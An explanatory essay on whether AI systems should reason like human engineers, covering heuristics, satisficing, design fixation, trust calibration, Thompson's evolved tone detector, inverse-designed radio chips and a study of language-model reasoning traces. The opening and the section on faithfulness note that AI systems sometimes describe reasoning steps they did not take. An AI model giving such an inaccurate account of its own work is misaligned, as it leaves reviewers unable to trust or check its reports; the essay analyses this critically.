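# Should AI systems reason like human engineers? Differences in problem-solving and what they mean for trust

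## How engineers reason, and what trust in a machine means

Engineers make things that meet a need, such as a bridge, a circuit, a program or a calculation that other people will build on. Until recently, people did nearly all of the thinking in this work, and engineers judged a colleague's design partly by how it performed and partly by following the reasoning behind it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also produce designs, code and mathematical proofs, many of which work. But the systems often reach them by steps that no engineer would take, and some describe steps they did not take. Anyone who has to approve the output must therefore decide whether a machine has to reason like an engineer before people can trust it. The answer depends on how engineers reason and on what it means to trust a machine.

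### Heuristics and good-enough answers

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort but isn't guaranteed to work. Billy Vaughn Koen, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, based his account of engineering on heuristics. In *How the Academic Community Views Continuing Education*, Koen (1994) equates engineering design with the use of engineering heuristics and describes a heuristic as "unjustified, incapable of justification, and potentially fallible".

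One of Koen's examples is a rule from civil engineering classes at the US Naval Academy for estimating what a building will cost. The engineer multiplies the building's weight in concrete by the price of hamburger meat, or by the price of sirloin if the building has a lot of electrical work. No law of physics or economics links construction costs to meat prices, and the rule will fail if they stop moving together.

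On this account, engineers use such rules to bring about the best change they can in a poorly understood situation with the resources they have. What counts as best depends on the job. A specification is the written goals and limits that a result must meet, and an engineer who receives one for a Ford Mustang and delivers a Mercedes has done the job badly. Time is also a resource. Koen liked to ask audiences how many ping-pong balls would fit in the room. Non-engineers typically gave no answer, while engineers estimated if they had fifty seconds and measured and calculated if they had longer. One construction engineer gave a surprisingly precise answer after counting the standard ceiling tiles and using the usual spacing of pillars in that type of building.

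The obvious objection is that the definition is too broad. The blog post *a critique of koen* (2011) recounts an objector who pointed out that someone betting on horses also uses the best available heuristics under uncertainty and on a budget. Koen replied, in effect, that those are horse-gambling heuristics and the definition concerns engineering ones. His reply identifies what sets engineers apart, even if it sounds evasive. They use the particular set of rules their profession has built up. A machine could fit the general pattern without using any of those rules.

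Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough. Economists had long assumed that a decision-maker has near-complete knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best course of action. Herbert Simon argued against this "economic man" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933-1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the alternative back to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. A maximiser has to know the value of every option before choosing, whereas a satisficer sets a threshold, looks at options one after another and stops at the first that reaches it. This is a sensible way to choose when time and the ability to calculate are limited. The choice depends on the order in which options are considered, so two competent engineers with the same threshold can end up with different designs because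 different options came to mind first.

### A bracket from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has to hang a 20-kilogram instrument box on a workshop wall, with its centre of mass 150 millimetres out from the surface. The engineer first frames the problem by asking the client whether the box has to come off for servicing and whether somebody might lean on it. The answers go into the specification. The engineer then draws on memory, starting from a familiar kind of shelf bracket, a flat steel arm on a plate that bolts to the wall. That choice splits the job into modules (the arm, the plate with its bolts, and a cradle for the box) that the engineer can work on more or less separately.

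The engineer next makes a rough estimate for the arm. The box pulls down with about 200 newtons, so the bending moment M at the wall is 200 × 0.15 = 30 newton-metres. In a flat bar of width b and thickness t, the largest bending stress is 6M/(bt²). For a bar 40 millimetres wide and 6 thick, that comes to 125 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to bend permanently at around 250, so the bar is twice as strong as the load requires. The engineer wants a factor of three, to cover bad welds, visitors leaning on the box and anything nobody has thought of. A machine may drop this safety margin if nobody writes it into the specification. A bar about 7.4 millimetres thick would provide it. The supplier stocks 8, which brings the stress down to about 70 megapascals, and the engineer satisfices by taking that bar without looking for anything lighter.

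For the test, the engineer hangs 60 kilograms from a prototype. The arm holds, but the top bolt starts to pull out of the wall, because the estimate covered only the arm, not the fixings. The pull on that bolt is roughly the moment divided by the distance between the bolts. Under the test load, it is 1,800 newtons with the bolts 50 millimetres apart and half that at 100 millimetres. So the engineer redraws the plate and tests again. A colleague who reads the notes can follow each step and would probably have asked about the bolts.

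### What experts see, and what they miss

Experience matters most in recalling a suitable past design, the step that looks easiest in that story. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 cards, each with a textbook mechanics problem, by how they would solve the problems. They could not use pencil or paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The doctoral students took about 45 seconds a problem, and the undergraduates about 30.

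The piles differed in content. Novices grouped problems that looked alike, under labels such as "blocks on inclined planes". Experts grouped problems governed by the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the objects in them had nothing in common. Chi and her colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, so that problems that looked alike could fall under different laws and problems that looked different could fall under the same one. One novice filed two of them under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, though both depend on conservation of momentum. A physics professor grouped all but one of the problems as intended.

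The contrast between experts and novices is less clear-cut than textbooks tend to make it. The original study had only eight people in each group. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the exercise with three whole classes and got results that contrast with the original ones. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two problems had similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on the underlying structure, but misleading surface similarities clearly hurt their performance.

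Remembering an existing solution can also narrow a designer's search for new ones, which psychologists call design fixation. David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term in 1991 and described it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) recounts how Jansson and Smith asked student designers for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the students also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, including features that contradicted the brief. For instance, the coffee-cup brief, reproduced in the problem catalogue entry *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, forbade straws and mouthpieces. Students who saw the pictures tended to copy key features from them, even when instructed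 to avoid particular ones.

Engineers who teach design also seem prone to fixation. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues asked engineering design academics at a 2008 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, to devise ways of shelling peanuts quickly without electricity. Those who saw a poor example solution showed statistically significant fixation and only partly noticed the example's effect on them. A third group received the same example along with prompts, such as analogies and a list of energy sources, which reduced the fixation. Crilly and Cardoso warn that nearly all such experiments study early idea generation in open-ended tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to detailed design. The peanut study is still directly relevant to trust in human work, because engineers can honestly describe how they reached a design and leave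 out something that shaped it.

### Problems with and without a fixed method

A second person could check the answer to the physics cards or the bracket in minutes, but much of engineering has no answer that can be checked so quickly. Jonassen (2000), in *Toward a design theory of problem solving*, classified problems by how well structured and complex they are, and by how much they depend on knowledge of a particular field. A well-structured problem has a clear goal and a known method, while an ill-structured one has unclear goals, several acceptable answers and no fixed method.

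EduTechWiki's *Problem solving* lists the eleven types that came out of this:

- logical problems
- algorithmic problems
- story problems (the word problems of school textbooks)
- rule-using problems
- decision making
- troubleshooting
- diagnosis and solution
- strategic performance, such as flying an aircraft
- case analysis
- design
- dilemmas

Calculating the stress in a given bar is an algorithmic problem, whereas deciding what should hold a box up on a wall, and whether it belongs there at all, is a design problem. *Operationalizing Jonassen's Design Theory of Problem Solving* (Hurst, Litster and Rennick) places design among the highest types of problem in Jonassen's scheme.

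Jonassen offered his list of problem types to start a discussion, not to settle how problem-solving works, and he revised the types in 2011. The list's most useful lesson is that skill at one type of problem may not transfer to another. *Compound problem solving*, a paper on engineering education, cites research against the old assumption that practice on textbook problems prepares graduates for the ill-structured ones they meet at work. Similarly, a machine's high score on exam questions is weak evidence of its ability to design.

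### Four kinds of machine

"AI" here covers several quite different things. One is a search algorithm, a program that generates many candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. For the bracket, an engineer would write a scoring rule that rewards low weight and penalizes stress above the limit. The program would then generate perhaps a thousand shapes, get a stress figure for each from a simulator, discard most of them, alter the rest and repeat, without requiring an arm or a plate at any step.

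A language model is a very large mathematical function. Developers adjust its internal numbers, using enormous quantities of text, until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. It writes one fragment at a time, and it can produce code, calculations and proofs because these are also text. Developers make a reasoning model by further training a language model to write intermediate text, its "chain of thought", before it answers. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a simulator, a file system or a test suite. An agent designing the bracket could draw it, run the simulation, read off the stress, thicken the arm and repeat the simulation. These kinds of system overlap, since many agents use reasoning models and an agent can launch a search algorithm.

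### Three meanings of "reasons like an engineer"

Suppose a language model, asked for the thickness of the bracket, answers "8 millimetres" and writes out the bending formula. Saying that it reasons like an engineer could mean that it delivers the results an engineer would, that it takes the same route (the actual process of getting from a problem to a result), or that its stated reasoning (the account it gives of its route) reads like an engineer's. All three may be true at once. But the model may also have arrived at 8 millimetres because many similar brackets in its training text have that thickness, and included the formula because formulas usually accompany such answers. Researchers call the degree to which stated reasoning matches the actual route its faithfulness.

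Simon made a related distinction in economics. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the goal under the given conditions, however the person arrived at it. Procedural rationality concerns the quality of the deliberation. Someone who only wants a machine to produce the same results as a human engineer is asking for substantive rationality.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be described at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what physical material it is made of. Multiplication shows how two systems can match at the first level and differ at the second. To find 23 × 14, a schoolchild works out 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230 and adds them to get 322. A machine that works by doubling goes from 23 to 46, 92 and 184, then adds those three doublings, since 14 = 2 + 4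 + 8, and also gets 322. The two procedures agree on every pair of whole numbers, so comparing correct answers can't tell them apart. Mistakes can reveal which one was used, since a child who forgets to carry the 1 in 23 × 4 gets 312, while a machine that loses the middle doubling gets 230.

In Marr's terms, "same results" is a claim about the top level and "same route" about the middle one. A system's stated reasoning is hard to place because it is another output, like the answer, so a convincing account is not by itself evidence about the middle level. "Same route" is also a matter of degree. Two engineers who both use the bending formula may do the arithmetic differently in their heads, and that difference wouldn't matter to a reviewer.

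### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on how people work with machines takes its vocabulary largely from *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. They treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output, whether or not the person trusts it. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An engineer with a deadline may use a stress figure from a program they distrust, and another may trust the program fully but redo the calculation by hand because company rules require it.

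Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trust is more than reliance because it counts on the other party's good will, so we feel betrayed when someone breaks our trust but only annoyed when a shelf breaks. On that view, a machine that has no good will and cannot take on a commitment can be reliable or unreliable, but it is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Mark Ryan applied the argument to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). C. Thi Nguyen disagrees in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He argues that a climber trusts a rope when she no longer stops to question it, which doesn't require the rope to have good will. The dispute matters for deciding who should answer for a failure. But an engineer deciding whether to use a bracket designed by a machine doesn't need to settle it, because trust in Lee and See's sense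 requires only an expectation and something at stake.

That engineer needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the machine is on the task at hand. Suppose a program gets 98 of 100 steel brackets right but only 60 of 100 carbon-fibre ones. An engineer who trusts it equally on both is badly calibrated, even if that level of trust matches the program's average. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it fails, and too little leads them to avoid using it where it would help.

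Lee and See also distinguished three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is its record so far, purpose is what its designers built it to do, and process is an understanding of how it works and whether that suits the situation. Engineers routinely rely on process when judging each other's work. The colleague who reads the bracket notes has no long record of earlier brackets to consult, but can still see that the bending formula applies and that nobody has checked the bolts.

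## How search algorithms find designs no engineer would draw

A colleague can follow the notes on the bracket because the engineer built it from parts that each serve a purpose. A search algorithm doesn't need to build from such parts, so its designs can take any form allowed by the format used to describe them. Some of these designs work very well and look like nothing an engineer would draw. The best-known early example is a tone detector from 1996, and more recent ones include radio chips from Princeton University.

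### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex to find a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by outputting 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a user can reconnect by loading a new string of bits. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines them by a simple logical rule (output 1 only if both inputs are 1, for instance) and passes on the result. The search was limited to a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, where each cell's settings took 18 bits to describe, for a total of 1,800.

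Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. With a clock, an engineer could easily tell the tones apart by counting the ticks between one rise of the signal and the next, because the higher tone would give a lower count. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond. If a cell took one second to respond, the faster tone would repeat about every five and a half hours and the slower one every two days or so. Many people thought that such fast parts could not measure such long intervals on their own.

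The search was a genetic algorithm, which treats each candidate's description as a string that can mutate and recombine. It began with 50 random strings. For each string, a desktop computer set up the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone (five at 1 kilohertz and five at 10 kilohertz, in random order) and recorded the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the absolute difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring of the existing strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to become parents. Most offspring combined pieces of two parents, and random mutation flipped an average of two or three bits in each.

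Thompson also had to revise the scoring rule. His earlier attempts failed because he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and a search of this kind needs a score that rises with every small improvement. He also weighted the two averages slightly differently, so that a circuit passing its input straight through would score zero. Without that correction, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

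The best circuit changed as follows over the generations:

- At the start, it produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input.
- By generation 220, it was more or less copying the input to the output.
- By 650, the output mostly stayed high for the 1-kilohertz tone but still copied the other one.
- By 1,100, the output for the 1-kilohertz tone was an almost perfectly steady 5 volts.
- By 1,400, that tidy behaviour had gone. The output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms.
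- By 2,800, the two levels had swapped over, which cost nothing because the score ignored the sign. The only remaining defect was rapid glitching on the 10-kilohertz tone.
- By 3,500, the circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared at around generation 4,100.

Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The whole run took two to three weeks, most of it spent testing candidates for five seconds each.

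Partway through the search, at generation 2,550, the waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", Thompson writes. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally jumps to one of two voltages. Designers call these voltages 0 and 1 and avoid arrangements in which the output stays between them. Nothing in the bit string or the score ruled out such arrangements, so the search could use them.

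### Cells with no wire to the output

The finished circuit is a tangle of feedback loops with no recognizable modules. To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first traced every wired path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on one. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and scored the circuit again. If the score didn't drop, the program left that cell fixed and tried another. In the end, 68 of the 100 cells could be fixed at the same time, and the circuit still worked using the other 32.

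Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the circuit's output, so fixing their values should have made no difference. Fixing some in the top-left corner caused slight problems, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But fixing one other cell made the circuit perform much worse, even though no neighbour took that cell's result as an input. Thompson concluded that these cells must be influencing the others by some means other than the normal wires. He suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, but did not establish which. Chip designers normally treat both effects as interference and try to suppress them, but at least one of them seems to have been part of how this circuit worked.

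During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit works perfectly over that range. At 31.2 °C it even has some margin, giving a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The output for the 10-kilohertz tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1-kilohertz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit can measure time only by the physical behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

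He also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 area of the same chip, where the cells are nominally identical but differ slightly in their electrical properties. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. So the winning circuit depended mildly on the electrical quirks of the cells it evolved on, and its close relatives depended on slightly different ones. This test didn't directly measure how the circuits would perform on a second chip. Thompson expected chips to differ too, and proposed testing every candidate on about ten of them at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

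### Radio chips designed backwards

Thompson's task was a demonstration, but radio chips are a commercial product. At 30 gigahertz a radio wave is a centimetre long in air, and shorter inside a chip, so the shape of a metal strip there affects how much of a signal passes through, how much bounces back and how much leaks into the metal next to it. Engineers usually pick a known structure, such as a spiral or a transformer, and adjust its dimensions in simulation. Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, describes this in the abstract of a 2026 IEEE IMS talk, *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, as work by "thumb rules" and standard templates, and sees no reason to believe that it gives the best results.

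In inverse design, the engineer states the behaviour they want, and a computer looks for a shape that has it. In Karahan, Shao and Sengupta's *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (2024), the shape is a grid of 12 by 12 squares, each either metal or bare. That allows 2¹⁴⁴ patterns, a 44-digit number. Full electromagnetic simulation is far too slow to score the patterns in a large search.

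The group therefore trained an emulator, a neural network that predicts the simulator's output from a picture of the pattern. An antenna of this kind has two ports, where signals enter and leave. The emulator predicts how strongly a wave entering at each port bounces back and how strongly it comes out at the other. It predicts three of these quantities, called scattering parameters, at each of 81 frequencies between 20 and 40 gigahertz, for a total of 243 numbers. To train it, Karahan and colleagues ran 300,000 fast simulations and then 128,000 accurate ones.

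After that, a genetic algorithm runs the search, working on about 4,000 patterns at a time. The emulator scores all of them in less than a second, and a hundred generations take about two minutes. In one of the resulting antennas, one port works at 28.3 gigahertz and the other at 30.3, with little leakage between them.

In December 2024, Karahan, Liu, Gupta and colleagues published a broader version of the method in *Nature Communications*, covering filters, power splitters and resonators as well as antennas. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of that paper, describes grids from 10 by 10 squares up to 25 by 25, with a separate emulator for each size. The researchers had a handful of the designs made, and these performed much as the emulators had predicted. A chip 300 micrometres square took about 6 minutes to design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. This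 comparison overstates the time saved if the 6 minutes exclude the hundreds of thousands of simulations needed to train the emulator, though a trained emulator can be reused for many designs.

The group's most impressive measured result is an amplifier described in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023). Karahan, Liu and Sengupta used a search to design its output network, the arbitrary-looking metal structure that carries the signal from the transistors to the next component. The amplifier works from 30 to 94 gigahertz, delivers a maximum of 47 to 89 milliwatts depending on the frequency, and turns 16% to 24.7% of its supply power into added signal power.

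*AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), which retells a June 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article by Sengupta, reports that the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The published comparison for this amplifier is narrower and shows a record only for bandwidth. Liu, Karahan and Sengupta wrote in *IEEE Microwave and Wireless Components Letters* that it covers a wider band than any other reported silicon amplifier at these frequencies whose peak efficiency is above 20%.

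The method also works at larger scales. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) uses it to design a part that joins the outputs of two amplifiers. The squares in this part are 1.8 millimetres wide instead of a few hundredths of a millimetre. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes an amplifier designed in the same way that delivered about 25 watts in measurements.

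### Can people understand the chips?

In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says of the Princeton structures: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." That claim is true in one sense but misleading in others.

The structures are patterns of metal and insulator, and Maxwell's equations govern them like any other antenna or filter. A simulator can calculate the current at every point in the pattern, and an instrument can measure the output at each port. Because the metal contains no transistors, the scattering parameters give the designer of the neighbouring circuit nearly all the information they need. An engineer can therefore use the structure as a module with a known interface, even if its pattern looks like a QR code.

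The emulator is more opaque. Nobody can tell from its internal numbers why it predicts a particular reflection, and its predictions can be wrong. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding one square of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. Neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps, so a search that relies on a network can end up with a layout that fails in full simulation. That is a good reason to simulate the final design in full, as *K-TRAIL* recommends. The emulator is used only to find the design and is not part of the finished chip, so if the full simulation and the measurements agree, it no longer matters how the emulator made its predictions.

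People can't explain the pixel pattern part by part, because the effect of each patch depends on all the metal around it. In a conventional layout, an engineer can state a spiral's inductance and predict roughly what another turn would do. With the pixel pattern, the engineer has to simulate the whole structure again to find out what a change would do. People can confirm that the pattern works and calculate how, but they can't reduce the calculation to a few rules for repairing this design or sketching the next one.

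Some of the pattern may serve no purpose. Saha and colleagues point out that many different layouts can have nearly the same response, and which one a search finds is partly chance. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* says that every bend and gap improves performance, which is probably wrong. In Thompson's circuit, 68 cells turned out to be unnecessary, and nobody could have picked them all out from the diagram.

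Thompson's circuit is harder to understand than the Princeton group's designs. The Princeton group scores its candidates with a model of the physics, so apart from errors in the model, a design can only use effects that the model includes. Thompson scored his candidates on the chip itself, so the search could use any effect in the silicon, and afterwards he could only suggest which ones it had used.

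### Why engineers restrict themselves

People could not have designed the tone detector on paper. Thompson explains that they would have needed equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit, and would have had to consider all those interactions at every stage of the work. Since that is impractical, engineers break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, and restrict how the parts affect each other. They then treat a group of parts as a single part and repeat the process at the next level up. This method, called abstraction, lets them design an adder without considering the transistors inside its logic gates, and a processor without considering the gates inside its adders.

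Digital logic is one of these restrictions. If every output is read only as 0 or 1, and a clock delays each stage until the voltages have settled, a designer can ignore everything the voltages do in between. Symmetry also saves work, because the analysis of one half of a symmetrical circuit often applies to the other. Modules make designs repairable. When the top bolt of the bracket started to pull out of the wall, the engineer redrew the plate without changing the arm.

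Engineers never look at most of the designs that would work. A search algorithm can consider them because it doesn't need to predict from first principles what a design will do. It can test the design instead, and a tangled layout is no harder to test than a tidy one. Modules don't help such a search unless someone sets it up so that they do. Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked modules, since nothing in the way the bits described the circuit favoured them.

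A requirement affects the search only if it is built into the description of the candidates, the score or the test conditions. In Thompson's experiment, the chip's design ensured that no string of bits could damage it. To score well, a circuit had to produce two clearly different voltages, so the finished circuit behaves digitally at its output, whatever happens inside. The test took place within a ten-degree temperature range, which is the range in which the circuit works perfectly. An engineer would have assumed other requirements without being told, such as that the circuit should run in a cold room. Unstated requirements are a common source of failure in machine-made designs.

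Zolkov, Chenna and Hashemi (2026) give good evidence in *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* that the freest search doesn't necessarily find the best designs. They designed quadrature couplers, which split a signal into two halves a quarter of a cycle apart, on a chip with several layers of metal. With three layers of metal and two of connections between them, each square of the grid has 13 possible states. Most combinations are useless, because the metal doesn't join up or two signals short together.

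Zolkov and colleagues compared several search methods using the same full simulation. A search that adjusted only the overall width, spacing and diameter of a standard shape stalled. One that flipped individual squares made progress but needed many simulations. A third did better than either. It had 247 separate adjustments to widths, positions and layers along each conductor, and a program rejected any layout that broke the rules.

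The researchers then trained a neural network to compress valid layouts into a few hundred numbers and rebuild them, and let the search change those numbers instead. A small change to these numbers shifts or widens a whole strip of metal. This version reached the target with about a quarter of the simulations that the 247 adjustments had needed, and 45 times fewer than flipping squares, though the second figure comes from a single run of the square-flipping search. Three couplers made this way worked when the researchers measured them.

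So a rule like "keep the metal connected" is useful to a machine as well, because it removes huge numbers of hopeless candidates. The search needed limits looser than the standard shape but tighter than the free grid. It worked without an emulator, taking every performance figure from a full simulation, so an emulator's mistakes could not affect the results.

Engineers can also add restrictions for their own benefit. According to Electronics For You, the Princeton group's system has one mode that generates highly unconventional layouts for maximum performance and another that generates more traditional layouts, which are easier to analyse and debug. The group presented such a system for low-noise amplifiers at a 2026 conference, and the paper's title, as given in ISSCC KB's *Princeton University*, includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from 'Classical' to 'Non-Intuitive'".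 If that works as described, engineers can partly control how strange a layout is, giving up some performance for a more traditional one.

The group has also handed more of the design to the machine. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes a program that learns by trial and reward to choose the components' values and how they connect, before inverse design draws the metal that links them. The group had chips made from the results and measured them. Electronics For You, by contrast, states that engineers still decide the connections and that the AI only shapes the metal. Letting the program choose the circuit takes away some of the structure a reviewer could rely on, because the circuit around the strange metal may now be unfamiliar too.

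Other machines work with parts that engineers already use. In *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026), a language-model agent worked semi-autonomously with standard chip-design software to produce a radio transmitter for frequencies around 245 gigahertz. A radio engineer would recognize the transmitter's blocks, which include a Colpitts oscillator (a type about a century old), a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna. Engineers can check a transmitter like that block by block, much as the colleague checked the bracket. How foreign a machine's design looks depends largely on whether the machine starts from a blank grid or from what engineers have already built and written down.

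## How language models work through problems compared with people

Language models learn from human writing, so their work tends to look more familiar than a grid of metal squares. A reasoning model that designs a bracket writes about loads and stresses, splits the job into parts and sometimes stops to check a figure, much as an engineer might when thinking aloud. Researchers have tried to measure how closely models resemble people in this way on general problems, programming and research.

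### What 192,000 traces contain

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analysed 192,709 traces from 18 models. A trace is the text a model writes while it works on a problem. It is stated reasoning, so it may not match the model's actual route. From research on human thinking, they drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning in four groups:

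- properties that sound reasoning should have, such as logical coherence (not contradicting oneself)
- controls over the work, such as choosing a strategy, or self-awareness (judging what one knows and whether one can solve the problem)
- ways of organizing knowledge, such as by cause and effect, by rank or by position in space
- operations, such as checking a step, going back to an earlier one, or abstraction (drawing a general principle from particular cases)

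The operations include forward chaining, which works from known facts towards the goal, and backward chaining, which works back from the goal to what it requires. The engineer in the bracket example chained forward from the load to the stress, and backward from a safety factor of three to the thickness that would provide it.

Most of the traces came from 16 open-weight text models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Each answered about 10,600 questions. The rest came from an audio model and a collection of image problems. Kargupta and colleagues left out commercial models because those reveal only a summary of their chain of thought. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marked the passages that showed each element. The researchers also recorded 54 traces from 18 people thinking aloud.

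To link elements to success, they compared how often an element and a correct answer occurred together with how often this would happen by chance. Suppose that 50 out of 100 traces end in a correct answer and 20 contain abstraction. If the two had nothing to do with each other, about 10 traces would have both. If 15 do, the ratio is 1.5. The score, known as pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of that ratio:

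log [ P(element and success) / (P(element) × P(success)) ]

With natural logarithms, that comes to about 0.41 in this example. A score of zero means no link, and a negative score means that the element tends to accompany failure. Some of the averages look like this:

| Element | Share of traces containing it | Link to success |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 91% | 0.091 |
| Evaluation (judging one's own progress) | 53.5% | 0.031 |
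| Knowledge alignment (using the concepts of the field) | 20.2% | 0.234 |
| Spatial organization | 9.8% | 0.252 |

Kargupta and colleagues conclude that models rely on elements that do little for success and neglect more useful ones. These numbers support that conclusion less well than they seem to. Logical coherence appears in 91% of all traces, so even if it appeared in every successful one, its score could be no higher than 0.09 or 0.14, depending on the base of the logarithm. Its actual score is not far below that limit. The low score for evaluation is better evidence, since evaluation appears in about half of the traces and could have scored more than ten times as high as it did. People who read some of the traces also noticed that models often looked for contradictions but failed to recognize them or act on them.

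The study's central claim is that models narrow their strategies on ill-structured problems, where variety matters most. The narrowing is small, at one or two of the 28 elements per trace. On average, traces contained 39.7% of the elements (about 11) on algorithmic, story and rule-using problems, and 33.7% (between 9 and 10) on case analysis, design and dilemmas. In the second group, the models emphasized step-by-step order, logical coherence and forward chaining.

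The evidence that variety helps is harder to interpret because the pool mixes models of very different ability. The average link to success was 0.046 on the well-structured problems and 0.186 on the ill-structured ones. But two of the smallest models solved about 3% of the dilemmas while most of the others solved 90% or more, so anything that larger models write more often will seem to help. s1.1-32B also showed more variety than Qwen3-32B but was less accurate. Its traces contained 60% of the elements on average, compared with 38% for Qwen3-32B, and it averaged 62% correct across the problem types, compared with 81%.

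Models solved 79% of the story problems and 48% of the design problems, but these rates need careful interpretation. The 48% is an average across models whose rates ranged from 8% to 87%. DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model, scored highest. Design problems have no answer key, so GPT-4o judged each answer against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Success" on these problems therefore meant comparing well with another model's answer.

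The comparison with people is based on just 30 traces scored by human annotators. Self-awareness was clearly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the models', and abstraction in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the models'. The researchers recruited educated adults, but not specifically engineers, so the gap may be different for engineers.

Kargupta and colleagues repeatedly describe models as relying on forward chaining, yet in their comparison with people, the models showed more backward chaining. Both can be true. People leave much of their thinking unspoken, so a model may chain forward most of the time and still write down more backward steps than a person says aloud. But the comparison does not support the idea that people plan back from the goal while machines only work forward from the facts.

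### Dominoes on a checkerboard

A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference in abstraction. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8-by-8 checkerboard, and the goal is to cover the other 62 squares with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. This is impossible because every domino covers one square of each colour, but the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

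One participant solved this in 166 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The person imagined painting the board like a chessboard and, after being briefly unsure about the corners, worked out that both were black. They concluded that there would be more white squares than black and stopped without checking.

DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens, 46 times as many. It went along the diagonal square by square and wrongly wrote that the colours alternate, from black at (1,1) to white at (8,8). The colour of the square in row i and column j depends on whether i + j is even or odd, and along this diagonal i + j is always even. The model later raised the possibility that the corners had the same colour, and went back to check. But it also wrote that the black and white counts were balanced while the parity of i + j was not, which can't be true, because the parity of i + j decides the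 colour. Its verdict of impossibility is correct, but its argument contradicts itself. Someone who checked only the verdicts would have rated the person and the model equally.

Models sometimes write less than people. On a question about reforming how the US pays for health care, DeepSeek-R1 used 747 tokens and a person used 2,071. The person searched the web, found four types of health-care system, ranked them on three goals and was surprised when the ranking favoured paying the doctor directly, without insurance. The model listed likely causes of waste and some standard remedies. Kargupta and colleagues give this as their example of a design problem, though it has little in common with designing a bracket or an amplifier.

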